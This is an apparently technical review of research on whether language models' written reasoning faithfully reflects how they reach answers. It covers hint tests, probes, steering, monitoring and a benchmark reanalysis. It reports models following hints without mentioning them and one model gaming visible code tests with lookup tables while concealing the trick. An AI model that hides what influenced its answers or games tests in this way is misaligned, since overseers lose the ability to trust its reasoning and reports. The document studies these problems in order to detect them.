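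Even with the log-ratio, the most important step of that chain, the multiplication, would add almost nothing to the score. When the model gets to "24% of 30% is", both numbers are already in the text, so it can work out 7.2% about equally well with or without the question. The sentence that copies the 30% from the question would add a lot. In answer tracing, by contrast, the largest jump came at the multiplication.

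Chain length also complicates the score. The formula sums over tokens instead of averaging, so long chains can build up larger positive or negative scores.

### The answer doesn't appear in the formula

A more basic limitation is that information gain measures the link from the question to the reasoning, while faithfulness also depends on the link from the reasoning to the answer. Suppose a model reaches its answer to the triangle problem, 30 cm, before it writes any reasoning, then writes out the Pythagorean theorem with the right numbers. This text depends heavily on the question, so it can score well. The score would be the same if the model had used the text to find the answer.

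An unmentioned hint could even raise the score. If the question includes a hint that steers the reasoning toward one option, the question as a whole has more influence on the text. A low score might still indicate that the reasoning has drifted away from the question, but that is only one kind of unfaithful reasoning.

Li and colleagues also used integrated gradients, which estimates how strongly each input token affects each output token, to study what influenced the final answer. In one logic problem, the chain was wrong and left out the premise that Gary is quiet, but the final answer was still right. They found that in such cases the chain had less influence on the answer than usual. The premises missing from the chain were often among the parts of the question that influenced the answer most, so the model seems to have taken the missing facts directly from the question.

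### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, three researchers from Michigan State University and Anthropic treat this shortcut from prompt to answer as the central problem. They set out three conditions for a faithful chain, where P is the prompt, C the chain and A the answer:

- **Sufficiency:** the chain determines the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once we know the chain, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. Here I is the conditional mutual information, H(A | C) − H(A | P, C).
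- **Necessity:** changing the chain changes the answer.

Information gain tests none of these, because all three concern the answer.

The researchers argue that the conditions are logically independent. A chain can be sufficient but unnecessary, as when a model writes out the triangle working after it has already settled on 30. It can be complete but insufficient if the model is only guessing, because then neither the chain nor the prompt carries much information about the answer. It can be necessary but incomplete if the model uses its written steps but a hint it never mentions also biases the answer.

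However, under these definitions, a sufficient chain is always close to complete, provided that both quantities come from the same distribution. The mutual information can't be larger than H(A | C), so if H(A | C) is low, the prompt can add little information.

### How to estimate them

To measure sufficiency, the researchers give the chain to a separate reference model and compute the entropy of its answers. Using a separate model avoids circularity, since they want to know whether the chain would inform an outside observer.

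This creates a gap that the definitions don't have. Suppose the triangle prompt contains the false line that gives 32 cm, the chain correctly works out 30, and the model then answers 32. The reference model, given only the chain, assigns nearly all its probability to 30, so the entropy is low and the chain looks sufficient, even though it supports a different answer from the one the model gave.

For completeness and necessity, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

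KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

One method computes the answer's distribution normally, then with attention (the mechanism that passes information between positions in the text) blocked from the prompt to the answer, and then with attention blocked from the reasoning chain to the answer. The divergence from the normal run should be low when the prompt is blocked (KL-DE, for direct effect) and high when the chain is blocked (KL-Nec).

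Here are some invented numbers for the triangle with the false line. Normally the model gives 32 a probability of 0.90 and 30 a probability of 0.10. Blocking the prompt changes these to 0.20 and 0.80, so KL-DE is 1.15. Blocking the chain changes them to 0.85 and 0.15, so KL-Nec is 0.01. Both results suggest that the 32 came from the prompt.

The model processes the prompt before the chain, so its internal state at each chain position can carry information about the prompt that never appears in the text. A hint could therefore reach the answer even when direct attention to the prompt is blocked, and KL-DE would not detect it.

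The third family of measures uses gradients. For each token, the researchers calculate how sensitive the model's loss on the answer is to a small change in that token's internal representation. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity and should be low, while Grad-Nec is the chain's share and should be high. The answer's own tokens account for the rest, so when one measure falls, the other usually rises, and the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. A longer chain also has more tokens to add up, which may raise its share even if no single step matters more.

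The entropy and KL measures use only output probabilities, but the gradient measures also require the model's weights, so they cannot be computed for closed models.

### A test on two models

To validate its measures, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using only cases where a hint had changed the answer. Four LLM judges checked whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. By that standard, 89.4% of Qwen's chains were faithful, compared with 54.3% of DeepSeek's.

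The entropy and gradient measures ranked the two models in the same order, but the KL measures did not do so reliably. KL-Nec separated the models clearly but ranked them in the wrong order, because removing the reasoning chain changed the answer distribution less for Qwen, the model that mentioned hints more often.

KL-DE had another problem in a model the researchers had trained to repair code. KL-DE's value depended heavily on how certain the model was of its answer, but didn't consistently rise or fall with that certainty. The researchers therefore rely mainly on the gradient measures and keep the KL measures as a supplement.

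This comparison is fairly weak validation, even for the measures that passed. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would still have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The differences were statistically significant, but they could reflect the models' different sizes and training, or perhaps how much each one writes, rather than faithfulness. To detect unfaithful reasoning, a measure has to separate faithful from unfaithful chains written by the same model, which this comparison doesn't test.

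KL-Nec's failure is hard to interpret because the judges looked for a mention of the hint, while KL-Nec measures whether the answer depends on the chain of thought. A model can mention the hint and still take its answer straight from the prompt, so part of the disagreement between KL-Nec and the judges may come from the labels.

### Training models to use their reasoning

The researchers also used the framework to change how models learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a model try many solutions and strengthens whatever earns a reward, including shortcuts. The researchers tested four changes to the training update that discourage the model from getting its answer directly from the prompt. The most consistently successful, CoT Gradient, lets only the token positions in the chain of thought contribute directly to the change in the model's weights.

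The first task was arithmetic, and the prompt included a professor's guess that was correct 75% of the time. A small model, Gemma3-1B, could therefore reach about 75% accuracy by copying the guess. Under ordinary training, it increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four changes made it mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made it more accurate when the guess was wrong.

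A "mention" means only that the guessed number appears in the chain. Since most guesses were right, a chain that actually worked out the answer would often contain that number anyway. A second check gives better evidence. The researchers altered the number in either the prompt or the chain and measured which alteration moved the answer more. Under ordinary training, the prompt's influence kept growing relative to the chain's. With three of the four changes, the chain had about as much influence as the prompt, or more.

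In the second task, Gemma3-4B had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing visible tests. It learned to write lookup tables containing the expected outputs. With every training method, it passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Ordinary training almost never produced a reasoning chain that revealed the trick. Three of the four changes made such chains much more common, which made the cheating easier for a monitor to detect but didn't stop it.

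In the third task, the researchers tested whether the effect carries over to hints the model never saw in training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 test questions. CoT Gradient and ordinary training gave similar accuracy without hints, and both models followed the wrong hints about equally often. But with ordinary training the model became less and less likely to mention the hints it followed, while with CoT Gradient the hinted value appeared in about 90% of the chains where the model followed the hint.

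The entropy and gradient measures mostly improved along with these behaviours. This gives the measures some support, because the comparisons use the same base model trained in different ways. The gradient scores are less persuasive because the training changes act on the same links between prompt, chain and answer that those scores measure. Entropy under a separate reference model doesn't have that overlap, but it can still be low when the chain points clearly to an answer that the model didn't give.

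## 2025: whether a flat probability curve means unfaithful reasoning

Answer tracing treats a flat curve as a sign that the model wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it already had. Testing this requires chains whose faithfulness has been checked in another way. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) got such chains from the hint test and compared the curves of chains that mention using the hint with the curves of those that don't.

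### The curves without hints

They tracked the probability of the model's own final answer, counting only the listed options, so the options' probabilities always add up to 1. They told each model to leave blank lines between its reasoning steps and cut the chain at each gap.

Many of the questions came from sets of commonsense questions (CSQA and StrategyQA) and multi-step puzzles (MuSR), on which earlier work had found that reasoning helps little. Others came from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

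They tested eight open models. Three were ordinary instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families. Two, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models, given extra reinforcement learning to make them write long chains of reasoning before answering. The other three were distilled models, trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model.

Reasoning changed the distilled models' answers in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the reasoning models. The probability curves mostly fit this pattern. The instruction-tuned models' curves were flat on most tasks, though they moved on GPQA, often without improving the answer. Qwen3-32B's curves were also often flat, except on GPQA, while QwQ-32B's probabilities shifted more even when its answer stayed the same. The distilled models' curves rose clearly, often with a sharp jump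 near the end.

These descriptions are of average curves. Lewis-Lim and colleagues stretched all the curves to the same length before averaging them, and they don't count how many individual chains were flat. If every chain jumps once but at a different point, the average is a smooth slope that matches none of them. The 24% is also an average. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 32% to 89% on the LSAT's analytical reasoning questions but lowered it from 85% to 84% on CSQA.

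### Adding the hints

The second half of the experiment used CSQA and GPQA with the professor and metadata hints. GPT-4.1 judged whether each chain acknowledged that the hint influenced the answer. A chain that mentioned the metadata but gave other reasons for choosing the hinted option didn't count.

The last column below averages their scores over both hints and both question sets. Each score is the share of hint-driven answers whose chain of thought mentions using the hint, corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

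| Kind of model | Answers changed by reasoning (no hint) | Admits using the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 25% | 0.02 |
| Reasoning | 24% | 0.48 |
| Distilled | 65% | 0.26 |

In the last column, the instruction-tuned models almost never admitted using the hint, while the reasoning models did so about half the time. If reasoning that rarely changes the answer were a good sign of unfaithfulness, the two groups should have similar scores. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different sets of questions, but the gap is very large.

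Scores also varied with the kind of hint. On CSQA, the smallest distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, scored 0.42 with the professor hint and 0.02 with the metadata hint.

### Four combinations

Lewis-Lim and colleagues expected chains that leave out the hint to have flatter curves, because a hint that settles the answer should make that answer probable before the reasoning begins. They found all four combinations of curve and admission:

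| | Chain admits using the hint | Chain doesn't admit it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat curve** | QwQ-32B on GPQA. The hinted answer is probable from the start and stays so. | The reasoning models again, with the same high and fairly stable probability. |
| **Moving curve** | Distilled models. The hinted answer gains probability as the reasoning goes on. | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on CSQA. The curve rises in much the same way. |

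A detector that flags flat curves would correctly flag the top-right cell, but it would also wrongly flag the top-left one, where the model takes the hinted answer at once and openly gives the reason. It would miss the bottom-right cell, where the reasoning appears to lead the model to the hinted answer but the model doesn't admit the hint's influence. The researchers give only average curves for these cases, not counts, so we can't calculate an AUROC or tell how common each combination is.

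There is also reason for caution about the moving curves. On CSQA, which has five options per question, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got only 20% right without reasoning, the same as guessing. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model got 19%, although it scored 86% without reasoning on LSAT reading comprehension. A model that can do that probably has some common sense. It seems more likely that asking for an immediate answer sometimes fails with models trained to write long chains of thought first.

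The answer entropy at the start, measured at the answer token, suggests the same thing. On a scale where 1 means all options are equally likely, the distilled models averaged 0.59 on CSQA. They favored some options yet did no better than chance, perhaps because they preferred particular letters, as Bentham and colleagues found weak models do. If so, their curves start too low, and part of the rise is unrelated to the reasoning. Lewis-Lim and colleagues think the jump near the end suggests that the model needed the whole chain, but a last step that states the answer would produce the same jump.

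### Easy questions and saturated probabilities

A curve can be flat because the question is easy, and the post-hoc reasoning that follows may still be faithful, as Lanham and colleagues pointed out.

It can also be flat because probabilities have a ceiling. With two options, the probability of the final answer depends only on d, the gap between its logit and the other option's:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

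If the reasoning widens the logit gap d from 0 to 4, the probability rises from 0.50 to 0.982. Widening the gap from 4 to 8 raises the probability only to 0.9997, so the curve looks flat even though the logits moved just as far. Lewis-Lim and colleagues noticed small increases even in their flatter curves, and when the probability is near 1, such increases can reflect large changes in the logits. Plotting log(p / (1 − p)), which equals d here, would show these changes.

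### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Some flat curves probably do come from answers the model reached early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for such answers inside five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the models only two-choice questions, such as whether a sentence contains an anachronism or whether a conclusion follows from some premises.

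At each layer of the network, a model's internal state at a given token is a long list of numbers, or vector. Cox and colleagues recorded this vector at the last token before the reasoning, for 500 training questions. They averaged the vectors for questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

To predict the answer to a new question, they measured how closely its vector aligned with w. A predictor like this, which uses a model's internal states, is called a probe. The AUROC in the next table measures how well the probe separates "yes" answers from "no" answers, not how well it detects unfaithful reasoning.

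The researchers also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, and checked whether the answer changed when they replaced the chain of thought with dots or with a version edited to point to the opposite answer. The ranges cover the five models.

| Task | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by removing the chain | Answers changed by a misleading chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
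| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning. These are also the tasks where reasoning barely improved accuracy on average. The probe's scores are slightly inflated because Cox and colleagues picked the best layer for each model using the same test questions.

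The anachronism results are the most useful for interpreting flat curves. The answer could be read early and removing the chain seldom changed it, yet a misleading chain overturned it more than half the time. So these models had an answer in advance but could still change it. A flat curve shows that the chain the model wrote didn't shift the answer, but a different chain still might have.

A weak probe result doesn't rule out an early answer either. In the logic results, the probe's AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was only 0.69, but removing the chain of thought changed none of the 50 answers.

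### Steering the answer

A probe may pick up something that merely accompanies the answer. To test whether w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's internal state at every token the model wrote, a method called steering:

x̃ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model toward yes and a negative one toward no. The control experiment used equally strong steering in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w flipped more answers than random steering for every model and task. Strong random steering flipped up to about half the answers, as we would expect if it reduced the model to guessing.

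The steered models often changed their reasoning to suit the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sentence about him look plausible. Others kept correct premises but drew the wrong conclusion. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then answered that they were not.

In a random sample of 200 flipped cases, an LLM judge found only false premises in 47, only a conclusion that didn't follow in 40, and both problems in 108. The last group matters because Cox and colleagues treat invented but coherent premises as evidence that steering changes a specific answer and doesn't just damage the model's reasoning. In this sample, damaged reasoning was at least as common as coherent reasoning from invented premises.

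Steering also continued while the model gave its answer, so some of the effect may come from steering the answer directly. Stopping the steering before the final answer would separate this direct effect from the rest, but the researchers leave that test to future work. They also suspect that w represents a general idea such as "impossible" rather than a decision about the answer.

Their one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, behaved differently. The probe exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even on those questions, steering along w flipped hardly more answers than random steering. There is therefore good evidence that small instruction-tuned models commit early on easy questions, but this doesn't explain the flat curves that Lewis-Lim and colleagues found in reasoning models.

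### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

All of this work counts a chain as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. In December 2025, Zaman and Srivastava challenged that label with experiments. They ran the hint test on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the professor hint, the metadata hint and a subtler one that marked answers with black squares. In every setting, at least 80% of the chains counted as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same chains.

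The filler-token test replaces the reasoning chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. In many settings, more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful chains passed, and the share was highest, at 60%, for Llama-3.2-3B with the black squares. For two larger models, the share reached 72%, but almost no chains passed with the metadata hint, except for Qwen3-32B on one question set.

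These results show that some chains of thought affect the answer without mentioning the hint, like those in the bottom-right cell of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiment. That alone doesn't make them faithful, because an answer can depend on a chain that misdescribes how the model reached that answer.

If these chains are only incomplete, as the researchers suggest, sampling more of them should eventually produce one that mentions the hint. Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor hint in at least one of 16 chains for close to 90% of questions. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains would also reach 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 0.89), and someone reading a single chain from it would find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the other two hints, sampling more chains made little difference with the small models.

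Zaman and Srivastava looked for traces of the hint inside the model using the logit lens, which converts the output of an intermediate layer into scores for words, as normally happens at the last layer. They applied it to chains of thought that never use words such as "Stanford" or "professor". These words still ranked among the top five candidates at some layers, often where the model wrote "answer" or "however" or began a numbered step. So the hint was active at those points, but the logit lens can't establish whether the hint changed what the model wrote, which is why the researchers call the method a coarse view.

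### Separating the two routes

Their best evidence comes from the probability of the hinted answer. Let x be the question without the hint and c the chain the model writes for it, and let xₕ and cₕ be the same with the hint. The direct effect comes from adding the hint while keeping the old chain, and the indirect effect from using the new chain without the hint:

direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

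indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c)

Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 0.05. If adding the hint alone raises it to 0.25, and using the new chain alone raises it to 0.55, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.50. Most of the hint's influence would then pass through the reasoning text.

With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. The direct effect was larger than the indirect effect for Gemma on two of the sets, and smaller for Llama-3-8B on two. The metadata hint's effect was mainly direct, and the black squares' effect was mainly indirect.

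This supports the idea that a chain of thought can pass on an influence it doesn't mention, and it doesn't depend on the distilled models' odd starting probabilities. The size of the indirect effect is less certain, because if the new chain ends by stating the hinted answer, the model can copy it regardless of the earlier steps.

The labels are also less reliable than the judge's 80% agreement with human annotators suggests. The judge had only 36% precision and 31% recall in finding chains that mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the filler-token test on chains that don't contain the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

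### Hints that nudge the reasoning

A hint could influence the answer indirectly without any step in the reasoning looking suspicious. At each sentence, a model chooses which fact to bring up, how to phrase it, and whether to go back and check something. The hint might make each choice slightly more likely to favor the hinted option. The model would have no particular reason to mention the hint, because doing so wouldn't help solve the problem.

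Many small increases can make an answer much more probable. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10 and each of 20 sentences raises log(p / (1 − p)) by 0.2. The probability ends at 0.86, but no single sentence raises it by more than 0.05. A detector based on the largest jump would flag this chain as unfaithful, while one based on the total rise would not. Neither result would depend on the hint, since an honest argument that builds gradually would produce the same curve.

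Whether such a chain is faithful depends on what the reader wants to know. Its steps did lead to the answer, so it fairly describes how the model got from one point to the next, but it doesn't explain why the model raised those points and not others. That omission is serious for someone who relies on the chain to find out whether a professor's opinion swayed the model, and the answer-probability curve doesn't reveal it.

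### Reading internal states at every token

Since output probabilities give so little information about what is influencing the model, another option is to track its internal state throughout the reasoning. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven reasoning models from three families. The researchers trained probes to predict whether a model's final response would be harmful, then applied them at every token to produce a curve they call a probe trajectory.

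Unlike the answer-probability curve, a probe doesn't require interrupting the model to force an early answer, so it avoids the problem with the distilled models' starting points. It also works for open-ended responses, where there is no list of options. But it requires access to the model's internal states and labelled examples of whatever it should detect.

For a single layer, the reading at token t is

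pₜ = σ(w · maxᵢ≤ₜ φ(hᵢ) + b)

Here hᵢ is the internal state at token i, φ is a small neural network that turns hᵢ into a shorter vector, and the maximum keeps the largest value so far in each position of that vector. The weights w and the constant b turn the result into a score, and σ converts the score into a probability. The full probe combines scores from about a dozen layers.

Keeping the maximum over all the tokens so far, a form of pooling, raised the probes' average AUROC to 0.925, from 0.720 for probes that used only the latest token. Without pooling, the readings changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next. Three LLM judges that read the written reasoning scored between 0.66 and 0.88 on the same prediction task, depending on the judge and the model.

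Chrabąszcz and colleagues then gave features of the whole trajectory, such as its trend, volatility and final level, to a second classifier. They tried 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 combinations where a single pooled reading had an AUROC below 0.70, the trajectory features raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average.

Some of that gain may come from better training labels, because the second classifier was trained on how the models behaved rather than on ready-made examples, as the original probe was. On the main harmfulness test, single-reading probes that were also trained on the models' own behavior averaged 0.960, compared with 0.964 for the trajectory classifier.

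The trajectories helped less with mathematics. When the researchers held out one category of competition problems at a time, the features improved the prediction of wrong answers by 0.063. The classifier did almost as well with the first 5% of the reasoning as with all of it, so some sign of a coming mistake appears very early. That sign could just reflect how hard the problem is.

None of these experiments involved unmentioned hints. The closest case is reasoning that looks safe but leads to a harmful response. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the single-reading probe and the trajectory classifier each caught only about 40% of these cases. The trajectory classifier did better in six of eight comparisons, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

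## October 2025: the first test against human labels

The hint experiments showed how probability curves behave on average, but someone reading a single chain of thought wants to know whether that chain is faithful. In October 2025 Shen and colleagues released FaithCoT-Bench, which tests how well detectors identify unfaithfulness in individual chains. They believe it was the first benchmark to do so, and published it at ICLR 2026, a major machine learning conference.

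### How the benchmark works

The researchers took 100 questions each from LogiQA (logic), TruthfulQA (misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra), three datasets that Lanham and colleagues had also used. They added all 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Bio), a collection of very difficult questions. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered in numbered steps, which gave over 1,000 usable reasoning chains.

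Two experts in language model reasoning labelled the chains in three rounds. In the first, each worked alone and recorded whether a chain was faithful, how confident they were, and, if it was unfaithful, which steps were at fault. In the second, they discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, and turned the patterns they kept seeing into a list of eight signs of unfaithfulness. In the third, they checked each other's labels against the list and discarded any case they still couldn't settle.

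| Sign | What the annotators look for |
|---|---|
| **Post-hoc reasoning** | |
| Selective explanation | The chain argues at length for the chosen option and neglects the others |
| Poor analysis of other options | The chain dismisses the rejected options with little or no explanation |
| Revised conclusions | Earlier steps change to fit the final answer |
| Unsupported confidence | The chain expresses high confidence but gives little evidence |
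| **Broken reasoning** | |
| Step skipping | The chain jumps to a conclusion without the steps it needs |
| Unexplained reversal | The chain overturns an earlier claim without giving a reason |
| Weak or irrelevant justification | The steps have little to do with choosing between the options |
| Invalid chain | Most of the steps are incoherent or irrelevant |

About 42% of the unfaithful chains fell under post-hoc reasoning and 58% under broken reasoning. Step skipping was the most common sign (24%), followed by selective explanation (20%).

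Shen and colleagues compared eleven detectors, a count that includes two simple baselines. One baseline flags chains at random. The other uses perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | earlier text))

Here c₁, …, cₙ are the tokens of the chain, and fluent text has a low perplexity. Five more detectors each test whether the answer changes after one kind of edit: adding mistakes, shuffling the answer options, removing steps, forcing an early answer or paraphrasing the chain. The last four are answer tracing, information gain and two LLM judges. Step-Judge checks each step for errors, and Faithful-Judge assesses whether the whole chain reflects how the model reached its answer.

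### The F1 scores

The table gives F1 as a percentage for the two open models, the only ones with scores for answer tracing and information gain.

| Questions | Model | Random | Perplexity | Answer tracing | Information gain | Step-Judge | Faithful-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Llama | 35.4 | 19.2 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| LogiQA | Qwen | 37.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 64.6 |
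| TruthfulQA | Llama | 42.7 | 40.5 | 50.5 | 40.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 34.8 | 5.7 | 45.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 76.1 |
| AQuA | Llama | 37.4 | 36.1 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| AQuA | Qwen | 40.7 | 45.2 | 36.4 | 39.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 |
| HLE-Bio | Llama | 43.8 | 52.4 | 76.2 | 9.5 | 69.2 | 79.2 |
| HLE-Bio | Qwen | 46.8 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

Answer tracing and information gain each do better in four of the eight rows. Information gain does better on LogiQA with both models, and answer tracing does better on HLE-Bio with both. On TruthfulQA and AQuA, answer tracing does better with Llama and information gain does better with Qwen. So a developer who chose between the two measures by testing them on Llama's answers to AQuA's algebra problems would have chosen the worse one for Qwen's.

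The scores also vary a lot within the same model. For Llama, information gain falls from 51.2 on LogiQA to 9.5 on HLE-Bio, while answer tracing rises from 45.9 to 76.2. Random flagging beats answer tracing in both AQuA rows and beats information gain in five of the eight rows.

The judges do much better than the probability measures. Faithful-Judge averages 72.2 over the eight rows, compared with 46.7 for answer tracing, 37.7 for information gain and 39.8 for random flagging. The only time a probability measure beats a judge is on HLE-Bio, where answer tracing scores 76.2 and Step-Judge scores 69.2.

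Shen and colleagues conclude that the logit-based methods performed worst. That isn't quite right on F1, where answer tracing has a higher average than every other detector except the two judges and adding mistakes (52.1). However, a detector can raise its F1 by flagging many chains, so we also need to look at Cohen's kappa.

### Agreement no better than luck

The paper's appendix gives kappa multiplied by 100, so 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement.

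| Questions | Model | Random | Answer tracing | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Llama | −15.3 | −15.6 | 8.3 |
| LogiQA | Qwen | −5.5 | −20.3 | 7.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | −11.7 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | −16.9 | −5.8 | 2.6 |
| AQuA | Llama | −10.0 | −3.3 | −2.5 |
| AQuA | Qwen | −9.1 | −13.8 | 8.7 |
| HLE-Bio | Llama | −21.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 |
| HLE-Bio | Qwen | −12.7 | −10.5 | −2.0 |

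Answer tracing's kappa was below zero in seven of the eight rows, so it agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance. Its average kappa was −9.6, lower than any other detector's except random flagging. Information gain's kappa was within nine points of zero in every row. For comparison, Faithful-Judge's kappa was about 46 on LogiQA and 65 on AQuA.

F1 can be misleading, as the HLE-Bio results for Llama show. Answer tracing has an F1 of 76.2 and information gain has 9.5, yet their kappas are nearly the same, at 5.4 and 5.0.

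We can find out what happened by working backwards. The paper doesn't list the counts behind each score, but accuracy, F1 and kappa together pin them down, because the number of chains in each category has to be a whole number. (Swapping the number of flagged chains with the number of unfaithful ones would leave all three scores unchanged, but other detectors' scores on the same chains settle which is which.)

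For Llama on HLE-Bio, answer tracing's scores imply 28 chains, 20 of them unfaithful. It flagged 22 chains, of which 16 (73%) were unfaithful, compared with 71% of all the chains. Flagging all 28 chains would have given a higher F1 (83.3 versus 76.2) and higher accuracy (71.4% versus 64.3%).

Information gain's scores imply that the test set had 40 chains, 20 of them unfaithful. It flagged only one chain, correctly, and missed the other 19 unfaithful ones. So the large gap in F1 comes mostly from how many chains each measure flagged, and neither measure meaningfully distinguished unfaithful chains from faithful ones.

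The same calculation works for answer tracing in every row:

| Questions | Model | Chains | Unfaithful | Flagged by answer tracing | F1 of answer tracing | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | Llama | 88 | 34 | 75 | 45.9 | 55.7 |
| LogiQA | Qwen | 96 | 32 | 81 | 37.2 | 50.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama | 90 | 39 | 72 | 50.5 | 60.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 97 | 34 | 76 | 45.5 | 51.9 |
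| AQuA | Llama | 77 | 22 | 30 | 30.8 | 44.4 |
| AQuA | Qwen | 87 | 36 | 41 | 36.4 | 58.5 |
| HLE-Bio | Llama | 28 | 20 | 22 | 76.2 | 83.3 |
| HLE-Bio | Qwen | 35 | 15 | 28 | 51.2 | 60.0 |

Answer tracing does worse in all eight rows than flagging every chain as unfaithful. Across the eight rows, it flagged 148 of the 232 unfaithful chains (64%) and 277 of the 366 faithful ones (76%), which gives an AUROC of 0.44 if we score a flag as 1 and no flag as 0.

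Answer tracing's signal may not really point the wrong way, because the random baseline also has a negative kappa in all eight rows. The baseline's average is −12.8, even lower than answer tracing's. Random flags should land above zero about as often as below it, so eight negative values in a row should happen only about once in 256 tries. On the two closed models' chains, the random baseline averaged almost exactly zero, as it should.

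The labels for Llama and Qwen probably overlap, so reusing the same random draw on the same questions might explain this, but a scoring mistake could too. The paper's label codes are also inconsistent, with 0 meaning unfaithful in the annotators' instructions and 1 in the worked examples. The safest conclusion is that answer tracing had no useful signal on this benchmark, though its scores may or may not have been reliably reversed.

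### Cutoffs and small samples

Shen and colleagues report each method at one setting and don't give an AUROC, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from the measures and how much from the cutoffs.

The F1 score for information gain varies widely by setting. Its best score, 57.8 for Qwen on TruthfulQA, comes from flagging 88 of 97 chains, and its worst, 9.5, comes from flagging one chain in 40. Choosing a separate cutoff for each set of questions would avoid such extremes, but it would require labelled chains from each set, which developers usually don't have.

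According to the appendix, answer tracing flags a chain if the logit of the correct answer falls from any step to the next. Even one small dip is enough, which would explain why the method flagged 82% of the chains outside AQuA. It flagged only 43% on AQuA, perhaps because models rely more on their written steps in algebra, so the answer's probability rises more steadily.

Answer tracing did worse than flagging every wrong answer, even though following the correct answer should have helped on these data, because wrong answers and unfaithful chains tend to occur together.

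The team's 2026 follow-up paper describes answer tracing differently, as tracking the probability of the model's final answer, which should increase. The benchmark's results are therefore strong evidence against one version of answer tracing, but weaker evidence against a version that tracks the model's own answer and tolerates small dips in its probability.

The samples are also small. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval for kappa is roughly ±20 points with 90 chains and ±47 points with the 28 chains in Llama's HLE-Bio row. None of the eight kappas for information gain is distinguishable from zero. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and it bolds individual scores as the best in their row without indicating whether the differences could be noise.

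The labels or samples may also have changed between experiments. Shen and colleagues report that 26% of Qwen's AQuA chains were unfaithful, but the detector scores imply 36 out of 87, or 41%. The set has only 100 questions, so leaving out some chains can't turn 26 unfaithful ones into 36. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, the scores for both measures imply 97 chains, but the answer tracing scores imply that 34 were unfaithful and the information gain scores imply 40. These differences are too small to explain either measure's poor results, but they are another reason not to read much into gaps of a few points.

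### What annotators can see

The most serious objection to the benchmark is that the annotators could see only the text, not the computation that produced the answer.

Sometimes the text alone shows that something is wrong. One question describes a New Yorker who became famous in the 1980s for a controversial act and ends with "His name is 'Bernie' what?" The model reasons that the answer must start with "Bernie", then picks "Goetz", which is correct but doesn't start with "Bernie". The annotators labelled this chain unfaithful because it gives no reason for the final choice. That label seems right, because something other than the written argument must have led the model to "Goetz".

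Other labels are harder to defend. In another example, the question is what "coma" originally stood for. The model writes that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and has kept that meaning, so it didn't originally stand for anything. This answer is correct and follows from the steps. The annotators labelled the chain unfaithful for overturning its earlier reasoning without explanation, but it's hard to find anything it overturned.

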